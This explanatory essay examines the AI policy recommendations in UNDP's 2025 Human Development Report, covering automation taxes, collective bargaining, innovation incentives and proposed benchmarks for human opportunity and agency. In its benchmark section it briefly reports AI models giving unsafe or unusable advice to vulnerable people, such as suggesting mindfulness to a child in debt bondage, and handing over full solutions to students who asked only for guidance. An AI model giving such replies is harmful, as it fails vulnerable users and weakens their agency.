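# Policy recommendations on AI in the UNDP's 2025 Human Development Report

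## The report and its premise that AI's effects are a matter of choice

Since 1990, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), the UN's main development agency, has published the Human Development Reports, a series of studies on the state of the world's development. Most editions pair national statistics with a long essay on one theme. The 2025 edition, *A matter of choice*, is about artificial intelligence, and its last chapter contains recommendations on work, innovation, education and health.

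The Human Development Report Office, a unit inside UNDP, writes the series and has editorial independence from the agency's leadership. Pedro Conceição directs the Office and was the lead author in 2025. Laura Chinchilla, a former president of Costa Rica, and the economist Michael Spence chaired the advisory board, and the governments of Japan, the Republic of Korea and Portugal contributed funding. The report's independence also means that it lacks formal authority. According to a disclaimer at the front, its findings and recommendations are not the official position of UNDP or of any member state on its Executive Board. Governments have no obligation to follow the recommendations.

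In the Human Development Report series, human development means widening people's real freedom to live lives they value, rather than income growth alone. It includes agency, which is a person's ability to set goals and act on them. In the 2025 report, Conceição's team treat people's choices both as part of human development and as the means by which societies can steer AI.

To track progress the Office uses the Human Development Index (HDI), a score from 0 to 1 that combines a country's life expectancy, schooling and income per person. It converts each of the three into a score of its own and takes the geometric mean:

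HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

Because the scores are multiplied together, a very low score in one dimension lowers the total more than it would in a simple average. The Office then sorts countries into four groups.

| Group | HDI range | Group average, 2023 | Example, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 0.800 and above | 0.914 | Iceland, 0.972 |
| High | 0.700–0.799 | 0.777 | China, 0.797 |
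| Medium | 0.550–0.699 | 0.656 | India, 0.685 |
| Low | below 0.550 | 0.515 | Ethiopia, 0.497 |

The index does not measure agency, so a country's score could rise while its people lost control over decisions that matter to them. This is one of the dangers the 2025 report discusses.

### The slowdown in human development

The world's HDI fell in 2020 and 2021, and its recovery since then has been weak. UNDP projected that the rise for 2024 would be less than a quarter of the average yearly rise and the smallest since 1990, excluding the crisis years at the start of the decade. The gap between very high and low HDI countries had shrunk for decades, but it grew over the four years before the report and was about 0.4 points in 2023.

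Before the pandemic, the world was on course to cross the 0.800 threshold by 2030. The delay now expected depends heavily on which years one extrapolates from. The 2021–2024 trend gives a delay of three years, to 2033, while the 2023–2024 trend alone gives a delay that may reach three decades. A rough calculation shows why these estimates differ so much. The world average in 2023 was 0.756, which is 0.044 short of the threshold. Closing that gap would take about nine years at 0.005 a year, but 44 years at 0.001 a year.

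In May 2025, the case for a longer delay rested on one year's projected change. The evidence for it is now stronger. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026), published on 1 December, put the rise in 2025 at 0.001, against about 0.005 a year before 2020, and moved the expected date for the threshold to around 2060. The projected shortfall is about 2.5 times larger in the least developed countries than in the OECD, whose members are mostly rich economies. The press release, UNDP's *Global Human Development Progress Derailed, UN Development Programme warns*, adds that every developing region remains below its pre-2020 path.

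Conceição's team describe a "triple squeeze" on poorer countries: finance from abroad is inadequate; manufacturing offers fewer opportunities, in part because of automation, which now includes AI; and trade tensions limit the options for exporting. This combination matters because many countries created jobs at scale and reduced poverty over the past two or three decades through factories producing for foreign markets. UNDP notes in a web article drawn from the report that low HDI countries increasingly skip that stage, with employment moving straight from farming to services.

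The 2025 *Human Development Report* calls AI a "development wildcard". If firms and governments use it simply to extend earlier automation, it will close off more of the work that poor countries could have offered. If it helps farmers, nurses and shopkeepers do more, it might open a path to development that does not depend on factories. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, also on AI, takes a similar line. It starts from the weakest development progress in 75 years and presents the technology as a rare way forward.

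UNDP attributes the weak recovery in 2026 to conflict, food insecurity and an unstable climate. The slowdown in the HDI explains why the Office looked for a new source of progress, but it is not evidence of whether AI is one.

### The premise, step by step

Conceição's team decline to forecast what AI will do to people, arguing that its capabilities alone do not determine its effects. Their main example is radiology. A decade ago AI became good at reading medical images, and many observers expected radiologists to lose their work. Yet demand for radiologists, whose job involves more than reading scans, is as high as ever. Similarly, passing a medical examination does not show that a model can apply the knowledge in a clinic, to a particular patient with an incomplete history.

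The 2025 Human Development Report argues that AI's effects depend on how people design it, where they deploy it and what they stand to gain. It gives the example of electricity. Factories that swapped steam engines for electric motors gained little until their owners reorganised production around the motors, and economists have used that delay to explain why digital technology took so long to raise productivity. An employer can also use the same AI model either to replace staff at slightly lower cost, with little gain in output (which the report calls "so-so" AI), or to let less experienced staff take on harder work. Which of these happens depends on taxes, labour law, business models and bargaining power.

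The report then argues that people will keep some advantages over machines, for three reasons of very different strength. The first is about ability. AI cannot frame problems as people can, and it sometimes makes things up. Such claims date quickly, and the team concede that the spaces where people do better are "in flux". The second is about preference. People still play chess against each other, though computers have long beaten every human player. The third is about responsibility. A model cannot answer for a decision on bail or surgery, and people want somebody who can. Preference and responsibility are stronger reasons than any list of things AI does badly, because they do not weaken as models improve. But they may protect less work than the team hope, since one accountable person can sign off on the output of many machines.

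From these steps the team conclude that policymakers should stop guessing which jobs will disappear and start shaping how people use AI. They propose three areas for action:

- **A complementarity economy.** Governments, employers and workers should tilt AI towards augmentation, which means raising what a person can do or creating new kinds of work for people.
- **Innovation with intent.** Funders and regulators should use incentives and new ways of testing AI so that its developers build in opportunities for people from the start.
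- **Capabilities that count.** Countries should invest in education and health, using AI to adapt and extend these services while making sure that people can use the technology well.

The team call these recommendations "strategic directions", meant to inform more detailed action that fits each country. The chapter has no budgets or deadlines and names no body responsible for implementation. This is understandable in a document addressed to nearly 200 governments, since countries as different as Iceland and South Sudan need different labour policies. But much of the hard work, including deciding who pays, lies outside the recommendations.

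The premise is a sound correction to technological fatalism, but Achim Steiner, then UNDP's administrator, overstates it in the foreword when he writes that AI's impact will be defined "not by what it can do" but by people's decisions about it. What a technology can do limits the choices available. A tool that does a whole job cheaply, for example, puts a different kind of pressure on an employer than one that does a tenth of it. The report's evidence supports the claim that capability leaves room for choice, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that capability hardly matters.

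### Who does the choosing

A commentator at UNU, the UN's university, endorsed without reservation the premise that governance choices will determine whether AI spreads progress or division. Juan Grigera, who studies technological change and development at King's College London, is much less comfortable with it. His article "AI and Development: Free Choice or Laws of Motion?" appeared in *Development and Change* in 2026. *The UN Says AI Is a Matter of Choice. Whose Choice, Exactly?* (King's Global Affairs, 2026) summarised the article on 1 December.

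Grigera credits the report with breaking international organisations' common habit of describing technology as a force that remakes the world regardless of what anyone wants. But he objects to its use of "we", which treats humanity as a single group that makes decisions together. Workers dismissed by an algorithm, citizens under automated surveillance and civilians in wars where AI picks the targets have no part in those decisions. Other people make them, inside systems that those affected cannot see into.

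He supports this with an analysis of the report's language. AI appears about ten times a page, and about twice a page it is the grammatical subject of verbs such as surge, promise or reshape. The report mentions the firms that design, finance and run these systems only in passing, if at all. The raw count proves little, since a report on AI will mention AI often, but the grammar is more telling. The overview opens with "Artificial intelligence (AI) has broken into a dizzying gallop", which is an odd start for an argument that people are in charge. It presents the technology as moving by itself, which gives the reader no reason to ask who controls it.

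Grigera also questions the word "augmentation", which appears well over a hundred times in the report. Some augmentation gives workers more discretion, as when an architect tests designs with generative software. Much of it does the reverse. A council officer who used to write replies to residents may end up approving machine-written text, producing more but with less discretion. Grigera attributes the steady demand for radiologists to limits on training places and staff shortages, and he cites a study that found more burnout among radiologists who use AI. If he is right, the example still counts against the forecasters, but it no longer shows that anybody chose augmentation and got it. Caps on training are also decisions, but they shaped the outcome without anyone having planned it, which is a less hopeful picture of choice than the one in the report.

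The report's fifth chapter, on power, answers much of this. Conceição's team define "power over" people as the ability to affect their prospects, change their options or influence what they believe and want. They treat the stakes as high when few people hold such power over many, when its effects on property, freedom or life are serious, or when it reaches into many parts of a person's life. They then ask what the power does, how its holders use it and who they are. On the last point UNDP is blunter than Grigera's summary suggests. The chapter names the companies that dominate the market. One firm takes 92 percent of revenue from graphics chips for data centres, and three hold 67 percent of the cloud computing market. The chapter also describes AI as a technology over which many people have had "precious little say". Most of them can only accept a website's terms or stay off it. In the previous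 Human Development Report, nearly 70 percent of people also felt that they had no say in their government's decisions.

The charge that the report ignores corporate power does not hold for chapter 5. Grigera's question still applies in another form, because the chapter fits poorly with the premise that AI's effects are a matter of choice. In it the team write that developers and the firms using their models often cannot effectively control what those models do. If so, even the few who do choose may not get what they chose. The team also argue, following the economist Amartya Sen, that what people pick is an incomplete guide to what they value. Social media feeds that learn from clicks can narrow a person's options while appearing to serve that person. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, a preprint from May 2026, extends this worry to large, irrevocable decisions.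 Its central claim is that AI can leave people with the appearance of such a choice while weakening the agency they need to make it.

One of the report's suggestions for creating a real "we" is to use AI to help large groups deliberate. It cites an experiment with a virtual citizens' assembly in the United Kingdom, in which participants discussed divisive subjects such as Brexit and migration. They found group statements written by a language model more acceptable than those written by human mediators. This is a useful result about finding common ground, but it gives the participants no power over a company or ministry that doesn't want to listen.

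UNDP has since moved some way towards Grigera's position. In a later article, *Where the AI arc bends*, UNDP staff restate the premise in terms of agency working through institutions, incentives and investment, and ask whose needs come first and whose voices can influence the result. Grigera wants the inquiry to go further and trace the money, chips and data to their owners. Without that, he fears, optimism about choice may end up sending public money, including funds meant for development, to the very firms that leave other people with less to choose from.

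Very different actors control the choices that shape AI's effects. A health ministry in a low-HDI country can decide whether its clinics use an imported diagnostic model and who checks the results. It has almost no influence over the data used to build the model, the price of access or the supplier's plans for the next version. Governments mostly control policies on work, schools and clinics, at least where they have the money and staff to act, but the direction of AI research is mostly outside their control.

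## Building an economy in which AI complements workers

UNDP proposes a complementarity economy, which would tilt the balance from automation towards augmenting workers. Automation would continue, and some people would still lose their jobs to it. The main economic argument for intervening comes from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who coined the term "so-so technology" for machines that replace workers without raising productivity much.

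### How so-so technology wins

Suppose an insurer pays a clerk $10 per claim processed. A machine would do the same work for $11, so the insurer keeps the clerk. Then the government taxes labour at 25 percent but doesn't tax machines. The clerk now costs $12.50 per claim, so the insurer switches to the machine, even though it uses more resources.

This does little harm if the clerk moves to an equally well-paid job, because the tax revenue continues. If the clerk stays out of work, the clerk loses the wage and the government loses $2.50 a claim, which is more than the $1.50 the insurer saves.

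Now suppose the insurer can buy a tool that doubles the clerk's output. The tool costs $2 for the time the clerk used to spend on one claim. In that time, the insurer spends $12 and gets two claims processed, at $6 each.

| Option | Cost per claim, no tax | Cost per claim, 25% tax on labour |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk | $10.00 | $12.50 |
| Machine | $11.00 | $11.00 |
| Clerk with tool | $6.00 | $7.25 |

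The insurer would choose the tool over the machine with or without the tax, so a very good augmenting technology may need little policy support. But the tool halves the clerk time each claim takes, so the insurer needs fewer clerks unless the number of claims doubles. Even if customers received the whole saving, a 40 percent fall in price would have to double demand to keep the same number of clerks. That is unlikely for insurance claims, whose number depends mostly on accidents. A doubling is more plausible for translation or legal advice, which many people go without because of the price.

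Augmenting a worker therefore does not guarantee that they will keep their job. This makes the other half of UNDP's definition, the creation of new kinds of work, more important. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, attribute three decades of slower employment growth to faster displacement of workers, weaker creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth.

### What people expect and what has happened

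UNDP's optimism about augmentation rests partly on a survey it ran between November 2024 and January 2025, mostly by telephone. The survey covered more than 21,000 people in 21 countries that hold 63 percent of the world's population. UNDP reports that, on average, 61 percent expected AI to augment their jobs and 51 percent expected it to automate them.

The questions only loosely matched those labels. For "augmentation", interviewers asked whether AI would help people find new job roles that do not exist yet. For "automation", they asked whether AI would significantly change or replace the person's current job, so a yes could come from a nurse who expected better software or a typist who expected to be dismissed. UNDP also counted half of the neutral answers as yes. If, hypothetically, 45 percent of people thought new roles likely and 32 percent were neutral, the published figure would be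 61 percent. Interviewers also asked whether AI would make people more productive at work, which is closer to what most readers would understand by augmentation. In low and medium HDI countries, 70 percent expected that it would, again counting half of the neutral answers as yes.

Estimates of job exposure are also inconclusive. UNDP calculated them with a method from researchers at the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work. In every HDI group, more jobs look suited to augmentation than to automation. But the largest share of exposed jobs falls into what the researchers call "a big unknown", where AI could do either, and comparing the two smaller categories doesn't show what will happen to these jobs. The estimates also don't account for whether workers have the equipment to use AI. In Latin America, many people whose jobs AI could improve do not use a computer at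 work.

Studies of how AI is actually used offer some support for UNDP's view. AI raised the performance of newly hired call centre workers more than that of experienced ones, and firms that adopted it to develop products saw higher sales and employment. Radiologists, a frequent example in the report, have taken on new tasks such as explaining what the software found and updating procedures as it changes.

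In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to other workers since generative AI became widespread. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. The comparison accounted for shocks that affected whole firms, but it cannot rule out every other cause. Beginners may therefore gain the most from AI once they have a job, but find it harder to get one.

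Higher output per worker may also add less to the economy than it seems. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise to match. UNDP had warned of such bottlenecks. It had also warned that a productivity gain in one industry raises total output only in proportion to that industry's share of sales. If an industry with 2 percent of sales became 15 percent more productive, total output would rise by about 0.3 percent.

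### Taxes on labour, capital and automation

The 2025 Human Development Report gives conflicting advice on tax. In discussing work, it warns that a "robot tax" on a specific technology may hamper innovation, and it prefers broader instruments such as a tax on capital income. Later in the same chapter, in discussing innovation, it calls for tax strategies that discourage investment in labour-displacing automation. A tax office would then have to distinguish investment that displaces workers from investment that does not, and a tax based on that distinction would in effect be a robot tax.

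Whether a tax system favours machines over workers depends on the country and the measure. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimate that the effective US tax rate on labour is 25.5 to 33.5 percent. The rate on software and equipment was about 20 percent in 2000, 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax reform.

US policy has since moved further from what UNDP recommends. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) estimates the share of a new investment's return that will go to tax. A 2025 law cut that share from 10.8 to 3.3 percent for corporate equipment, and from 20.2 to 1.8 percent for prepackaged software. The rate on a company's investment in its workers' skills was already 1.9 percent, so the law removed training's tax advantage over software. The effect on behaviour may be modest, as the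 Service expects the law's faster write-offs to raise business investment by only about 1.4 percent.

The bias is harder to find worldwide. *Globalization and Factor Income Taxation* (Bachas, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) estimates tax rates in 155 countries by dividing the taxes collected on labour and capital by the income from each. In 2018 the global rates were almost equal, at 25 percent on labour and 26 percent on capital. Capital was taxed at about 30 percent in rich countries and 19 percent in developing ones. These figures cover all capital income, including rents and the profits of established companies, so the rate on new machines could still be very low, and that rate matters more to an employer choosing between a clerk and a machine. Still, the American case is a poor guide for Brazil, where the rate on capital is 27 percent, or India, where it is 12 percent.

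Acemoglu and colleagues offer a way to reconcile UNDP's two positions. In their model, a government free to set both taxes should lower the tax on labour to about 18 percent and raise the tax on capital to about 27 percent in the US case. Employment would rise by 4 percent, and there would be no reason to tax automation separately. If the government cannot cut labour taxes that far, an automation tax of about 10 percent would raise employment by 1.1 percent, and it would work better alongside a slightly lower tax on capital. A capital tax makes every machine more expensive, including those far better than people at their task, while an automation tax deters only borderline cases like the $11 machine. The best policy therefore depends largely on whether a government can afford to tax labour less, which UNDP does not discuss.

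A broad tax may also do little to change how much firms automate. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that choose their level of automation to maximise profit, π. A proportional tax at rate t leaves them with (1 − t)π. The same level of automation maximises both π and (1 − t)π, so the firms automate as much as before. A tax on each automated task would change their choice. Real taxes on capital income are less neutral, because they can discourage saving and so make machines more expensive. But the broad tax UNDP prefers still looks better suited to sharing the gains from AI than to encouraging firms to use it to augment workers.

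Robot taxes are hard to put into practice because somebody must decide what counts as a robot. *Position* (2026) lists several versions, including a levy triggered by layoffs and the loss of tax deductions for automation. It proposes a "token tax" on the fragments of text that language models process, which auditors could check. Several American politicians and executives proposed levies on AI use in 2026. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) reports the commentator Dave Friedman's objections that suppliers define their own tokens and could shrink the count, and that prices per token fall so fast that any fixed rate soon becomes either too heavy or negligible. A charge on domestic suppliers would also favour foreign ones. A more basic problem for UNDP's purposes is that a flat token tax applies to tools that make a clerk more productive as well as to software that replaces the clerk.

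There is little experience with robot taxes. South Korea's so-called "first robot tax" was a change to a tax credit for investment in automation. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites research suggesting that the measure may have been a cost-effective way to create jobs. It also cites sceptics who think such taxes are hard to define, administer and justify. ITIF (2020), a US think tank on technology policy, opposed higher taxes on machinery because it expected them to slow wage growth. In the model of *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), taxing AI becomes worthwhile once people in cognitive jobs start to consider moving to manual ones.

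Where governments tax labour more heavily than the machines that compete with it, the most defensible first step is to end that difference. This does not require defining a robot, but governments must replace the lost revenue.

### Subsidies, connections and competition

UNDP also wants public money for research into labour-enhancing AI and subsidies for firms that adopt it. Funding the research is easier, because a public funder can choose projects by their purpose. A subsidy for adoption has the same problem as a robot tax, because firms can use the same AI model to augment workers or to automate their work. Governments could tie the subsidy to something they can observe, such as hours of training, but they would then pay some firms for training they had planned anyway.

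How the government spends the revenue also matters. In the short-run model of *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), a capital tax reduces inequality most when the proceeds fund a basic income. Spending them on a labour subsidy reduces it less, and spending them on an AI subsidy reverses the effect. The model does not single out labour-enhancing AI, so its warning applies to badly targeted subsidies rather than to UNDP's version.

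None of this helps people who are offline. In a contribution to the 2025 report, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology, estimated that mobile broadband covered 96 percent of the world's people but that 32 percent did not use the internet. Missing networks can therefore explain why only about an eighth of these people are offline. Most people offline have coverage but lack the money, device, skills or wish to use it. In the low-income countries of sub-Saharan Africa, a basic mobile data plan costs about 5 percent of people's income, 14 times the share in Europe.

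This is why the goal of universal and meaningful connectivity includes affordability, security, devices and skills as well as the availability and quality of a connection. None of these can substitute for another. The number of people offline had fallen to 2.2 billion by 2025, about a quarter of humanity, according to the ITU. That year, the agency estimated that connecting everyone by 2030 would cost $2.6 to $2.8 trillion. This is roughly $1,200 for each person offline, more than the average yearly income in low-income countries.

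For countries that already have good connectivity, UNDP recommends shared computing power, open models and public datasets, so that small firms can build AI products too. It also wants governments to integrate AI into digital public infrastructure, the common systems people use to prove their identity, make payments and share data. In India, for instance, AI that draws on many data sources can help farmers with insurance and subsidies in their own languages. Such systems depend on trust. False information about a new rule for Pix, Brazil's instant payment platform, reached more than 9.4 million people in 2025. UNDP concedes there is little research on whether public infrastructure and AI strengthen each other.

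Competition policy is meant to keep a few dominant suppliers from taking most of the gains. Countries with large markets have some leverage over these suppliers, but a small country that imports its AI can do little beyond policing local resellers.

### Bargaining over AI at work

Social dialogue takes place inside the firm, where managers decide how to use the technology. Uma Rani and Morgan Williams of the ILO show why this matters by describing algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, time and monitor work. In car factories, electronic instruction systems set the pace and record each worker's mistakes. Workers may have to watch several screens while doing physical tasks, and they often have to repeat a whole segment after an error. The pressure can cause the mistakes that the software was supposed to prevent.

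Virginia Doellgast and colleagues at Cornell University collected cases in which workers negotiated over such systems. At Deutsche Telekom, a 2010 agreement commits the company to retrain employees when automation affects their jobs. The works council, which represents employees and has legal rights over some workplace decisions, later spent eight months studying the effects of new digital tools. Management then agreed to draw up a plan of coming changes and discuss their effects on staff numbers and job content. IBM Germany's 2020 agreement sorts AI systems by risk and forbids automated decisions with immediate effects on employees unless a person oversees them. A council of AI experts and representatives of management and workers supervises the agreement.

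This has also worked in Las Vegas, where hotel housekeepers objected to an app that dictated the order in which they cleaned rooms. Their union had negotiated the right to bargain with 34 casino resorts over new technology. It used that right and its own data analysis to get the app changed. A later contract added severance pay for people who lose their jobs to technology.

Doellgast and colleagues identify three conditions behind these successes: limits on employers' freedom to dismiss or outsource staff, institutions that give workers a collective voice, and unions that include people in insecure jobs. The cases are good evidence that firms can operate under such agreements, but weaker evidence that the agreements change how AI spreads, because the researchers studied places where bargaining took place and had no similar firms without bargaining for comparison.

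The Deutsche Telekom agreement also has a drawback that UNDP doesn't mention. Under the agreement, automation should first reduce subcontracting, which protects permanent staff by shifting the loss of work to people outside the company. At KB Bank in the Republic of Korea, unions won the reversal of layoffs among subcontracted call centre staff whose work had gone to chatbots. But much of the world's outsourced office work is done in poorer countries, by workers whom German works councils don't represent.

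### What poorer countries can carry out

The ILO estimates that about nine in ten workers in low-income countries have informal jobs. Most of these jobs come without a contract or social insurance. A street trader has no employer to bargain with and pays no payroll tax, so neither a collective agreement nor a cut in taxes on wages would help. Organising is possible at the edges of the formal economy. In Kenya, people who label data and moderate content for AI companies took a subcontractor and its clients to court, and in 2023 workers from several such firms formed a union. These groups are still small, and unlike street traders, their members have identifiable employers.

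Informal work has one advantage that UNDP could have emphasised more. A self-employed farmer who uses AI to decide when to water or fertilise a field keeps any gains from the advice, and has no employer who could use the same software to dismiss them. UNDP gives examples of such precision farming in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. Whether AI complements these workers depends much more on their access to it than on their bargaining power, which is one reason the World Bank recommends low-cost tools that run on basic phones.

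Those who do lose work need income and a way into another job. UNDP recommends social protection, vocational courses that follow employers' needs, and training at work. It acknowledges that new jobs may appear in a different industry or region from the old ones. Retraining also requires basic skills that many pupils leave school without. These measures cost money, and many developing countries struggle to collect more than 15 percent of GDP in tax, a level that researchers associate with benefits for growth. UNDP hopes that AI will help by detecting fraud and evasion. It may, but much informal trade leaves no record to analyse.

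Tax capacity can grow by other routes. Bachas and colleagues found that trade liberalisation explains 17 to 37 percent of the rise in effective capital taxation in developing countries, largely by moving production into bigger companies, which are easier to tax. That took decades, but AI is spreading in years. Meanwhile, a finance ministry with little to spend must choose among the measures on UNDP's list. Cheaper data for farmers and traders will usually reach more people than retraining for office staff.

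## Steering AI innovation and cooperating across borders

Taxes and collective agreements influence how employers use AI, but developers and their funders decide what it can do. UNDP's second area for action, innovation with intent, focuses on these two groups. UNDP wants AI to speed up discovery by augmenting scientists. It also wants to change developers' incentives so that they design AI with human development in mind.

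### AI as an aid to discovery

Discovery takes more research effort than it used to. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years now takes 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. AI could help because it can search far more possibilities than people can. There may be as many as 10^108 organic molecules, for instance, and most of them are of little use. UNDP envisions AI finding patterns in the data while people form theories about what the data do not contain.

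The board game Go provides the clearest evidence that people can learn from a machine that plays better than they do. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the leading human player. The quality of human players' moves had barely changed for decades, but it rose afterwards, even when researchers excluded moves that players might have memorised from AlphaGo. But UNDP expects AI to contribute most to science by augmenting scientists, and to support that it needs evidence that a person and a machine together do better than the machine alone.

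UNDP also cites a study of materials scientists that seemed to offer more direct evidence, but MIT disowned it on 16 May 2025, the month UNDP published its report. UNDP reports that researchers with an AI tool discovered 44 percent more materials and filed 39 percent more patents, and that product innovation rose by 17 percent. The report's notes attribute these figures to a 2024 preprint by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, who was then a doctoral student at MIT, according to the technology news site The Decoder. In *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), MIT says it has "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". The document includes a statement from the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor advising against relying on the findings in academic or public discussion. Acemoglu's work on so-so technology supports much of UNDP's case for augmentation.

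MIT's review was confidential, so UNDP had no public warning. But a ministry that consults the report today should ignore these figures. It should also ignore a claim in the notes, from the same preprint, that 82 percent of the scientists felt less fulfilled in their work.

The remaining evidence is thinner, and none of it measures how much more a laboratory invents once its staff have AI. Archaeologists used AI to double the number of known figurative geoglyphs (giant ground drawings) at Nazca in Peru. Forecasts that combine AI models with human experts beat those from either alone. An AI system predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, most of which nobody has made. The share of scholarly papers that involve AI rose from about 2 percent in 2015 to over 8 percent around 2024, but this reflects AI's popularity more than its usefulness.

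Some of UNDP's own sources, however, report drawbacks to using AI for learning and research. People who relied on AI summaries of web searches learned less deeply and gave less original advice than people who did an ordinary search. AI may also help each person be more creative while making everyone's work more alike, which would be a serious loss in research, where progress depends on people trying different ideas. Some scientific uses of AI have produced flawed, overly optimistic or hard-to-reproduce results.

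The combined forecasts are the best support for the view that AI works best as an aid. But people improve on a machine only if they have information it lacks or can catch its mistakes, so the advantage of combining the two may not last in every field. Where a computer can check results automatically, a model can try many ideas and keep whatever works, and a person adds less. UNDP's view seems most likely to hold where results are hard to check and a person has to judge their quality.

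UNDP also argues that, regardless of AI's weaknesses, producing more scientific results is not enough, because the value of science lies in understanding and in discoveries that matter to people. Somebody must also decide which problems deserve the effort. For the most powerful models, the companies that own them currently make that choice.

### What a human development benchmark would have to measure

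AI developers compete for high scores on benchmarks, so new benchmarks might change what they build. Most existing ones measure technical performance, sometimes badly. UNDP wants new ones for wellbeing, opportunity and agency. It sees a precedent in its Human Development Index, which gave governments an alternative to judging progress by income. A session on the report at the Internet Governance Forum (2025), a UN meeting on internet policy, included a call for a coalition to develop the new benchmarks.

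Consider a tenant farmer who asks a chatbot whether to replace maize with sorghum. A conventional benchmark would check whether the answer suits the soil and rainfall. A test of opportunity would also ask whether the farmer can follow the advice, which depends on the price of seed and perhaps on the landlord. A test of agency would ask whether the farmer understood the reasons well enough to disagree. Wellbeing is harder still, because it requires a comparison:

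effect of AI = outcome with AI − outcome without AI

Nobody can observe the same farmer's outcome both with and without the chatbot, so researchers would have to give it to some farmers and not others, ideally at random, and then wait for the harvest. By then the developer may have replaced the model.

UNDP recognises much of this difficulty. It argues that many harms come from the combination of a model and its users, and that data on how people interact with these systems did not exist when it wrote the report. It also rejects any single score.

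Researchers have since built several of the pieces. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to UNDP's idea of opportunity. Following Amartya Sen, it distinguishes what people are formally entitled to do from what they can actually do. It contains 400 messages from fictional people in more than 80 regions, based on reports by UN agencies and human rights organisations. Each message leaves out a constraint, such as a lack of legal papers, that somebody from the region could infer. An AI judge scored the replies of 15 models from 1 to 5.

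Every model scored higher for understanding the person's situation than for giving usable advice, with an average gap of 24 percent. When a child in debt bondage at a Pakistani brick kiln asked for help, models suggested communicating clearly with his father and practising mindfulness. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol almost closed the gap, with 4.41 for understanding and 4.17 for usable advice, but it scored only 3.08 for safety. Kimi K2.6, which anyone can download, scored 3.06 for safety, although its advice was much less usable. GPT-6.1 Sol came first by a wide margin because the overall score leaves out safety, which supports UNDP's caution about single scores.

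The test has limits. All the messages are in English, and people from the regions checked only half of them. Gemini 3.5 Flash was both the judge and one of the models judged, although its scores agreed well with those of people from the regions on a sample of replies. Because the people in the scenarios are fictional, nobody knows what would have happened if they had followed the advice.

Agency is harder to define. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) breaks it down into six behaviours, including asking clarifying questions, correcting misinformation and leaving important decisions to the user. In one kind of test, a student asks for guidance but not the answer, and a model that gives the full solution loses 7 of its 10 points. The 25 models tested showed low to moderate support for agency. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at respecting users' unconventional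 values.

People may disagree about some of these behaviours, since an experienced user may want a quick answer rather than another question. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore advise against treating the results as a score to maximise. Their advice is sensible, but it creates a problem for UNDP, because a benchmark can steer developers only if they try to raise their scores.

Other projects are broader. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) uses 1,229 questions to test models on seven dimensions of flourishing, including relationships, meaning and health. ImpactBench, described in MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, is the project most similar to UNDP's coalition. It tests models in realistic multi-turn conversations. Its organisers launched it in October 2025 at a workshop of 80 experts from over 40 institutions, according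 to MIT Media Lab's *Towards Open Benchmarks for Human Flourishing with AI*. ImpactBench compares 14 AI systems on 18 benchmarks that experts submitted.

The four institutions behind ImpactBench are all American. The MIT Media Lab already expects experts to disagree about which behaviours matter, and a coalition that included farmers' groups, trade unions and low HDI governments would probably disagree more. But it would be better able to decide what counts as an opportunity in Malawi. None of these benchmarks measures how AI affects people's lives over time, which would require field trials as well as tests of models.

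### Making the incentives real

A benchmark changes little unless somebody's income depends on it, and public procurement is the most direct way to arrange that. A ministry buying an advice service for farmers can require bidders to show that their service works in local languages, on cheap phones and with unreliable connections. *Next-Billion AI Index* (Rawat, He and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible checklist, which rates systems as weak, moderate or strong on ten dimensions covering cost, practicality and fit with local needs. So far, the researchers have tried it out only in interviews with eleven people who build AI for these markets.

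Even a small country can choose between suppliers or pay a local firm to adapt a model. Governments do not seem to use this power much. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) found that they recognise the need for local-language AI but do not require developers to provide it.

With outcome-based funding, the buyer pays for results. If a ministry pays $2 for every farmer who uses a farming advice service, the supplier earns more when more farmers use it, whether or not the advice is good. If the ministry instead pays $10 for every farmer who harvests more than similar farmers without the service, the supplier has a reason to improve the advice. But the ministry must then measure harvests, and the supplier must wait a season for its money, which a large company can afford more easily than a local start-up.

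UNDP lists these instruments in a single sentence, along with public–private partnerships and regulatory sandboxes, which let firms test products under supervision. It doesn't explain how a ministry with few technical staff would run them. Its examples of national partnerships come from the Republic of Korea, Singapore and Sweden, which all have very high HDI scores.

UNDP also wants more research on AI safety, which it estimates makes up about 2 percent of AI research. The estimate is based on about 1.2 million articles published between 2017 and 2022. Most of that period was before ChatGPT's release, and the count excludes unpublished company research. Nor can a share of articles be used to determine how much safety research is enough. A stronger argument for public funding is that a company that publishes its safety methods pays the full cost of the research but receives only part of the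 benefit.

The most practical proposal for poorer countries is to develop small language models, which can run on a device without an internet connection and keep the user's data there. UNDP's example is InkubaLM, a model for African languages that it says performs as well as larger ones. The tasks it mentions are translation and sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative). Open-ended advice is more demanding, so a small model that translates well may still give poor advice. In tests by Iranmanesh and colleagues, two of the smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and LFM2-24B, scored below 1.6 for usable advice, and even these are too large for an ordinary phone.

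The World Bank's low-cost tools for basic phones, which it calls "small AI", could send questions by text message or voice call to a large model in a distant data centre. Farmers would probably get better advice this way, but their country would still depend on a foreign supplier.

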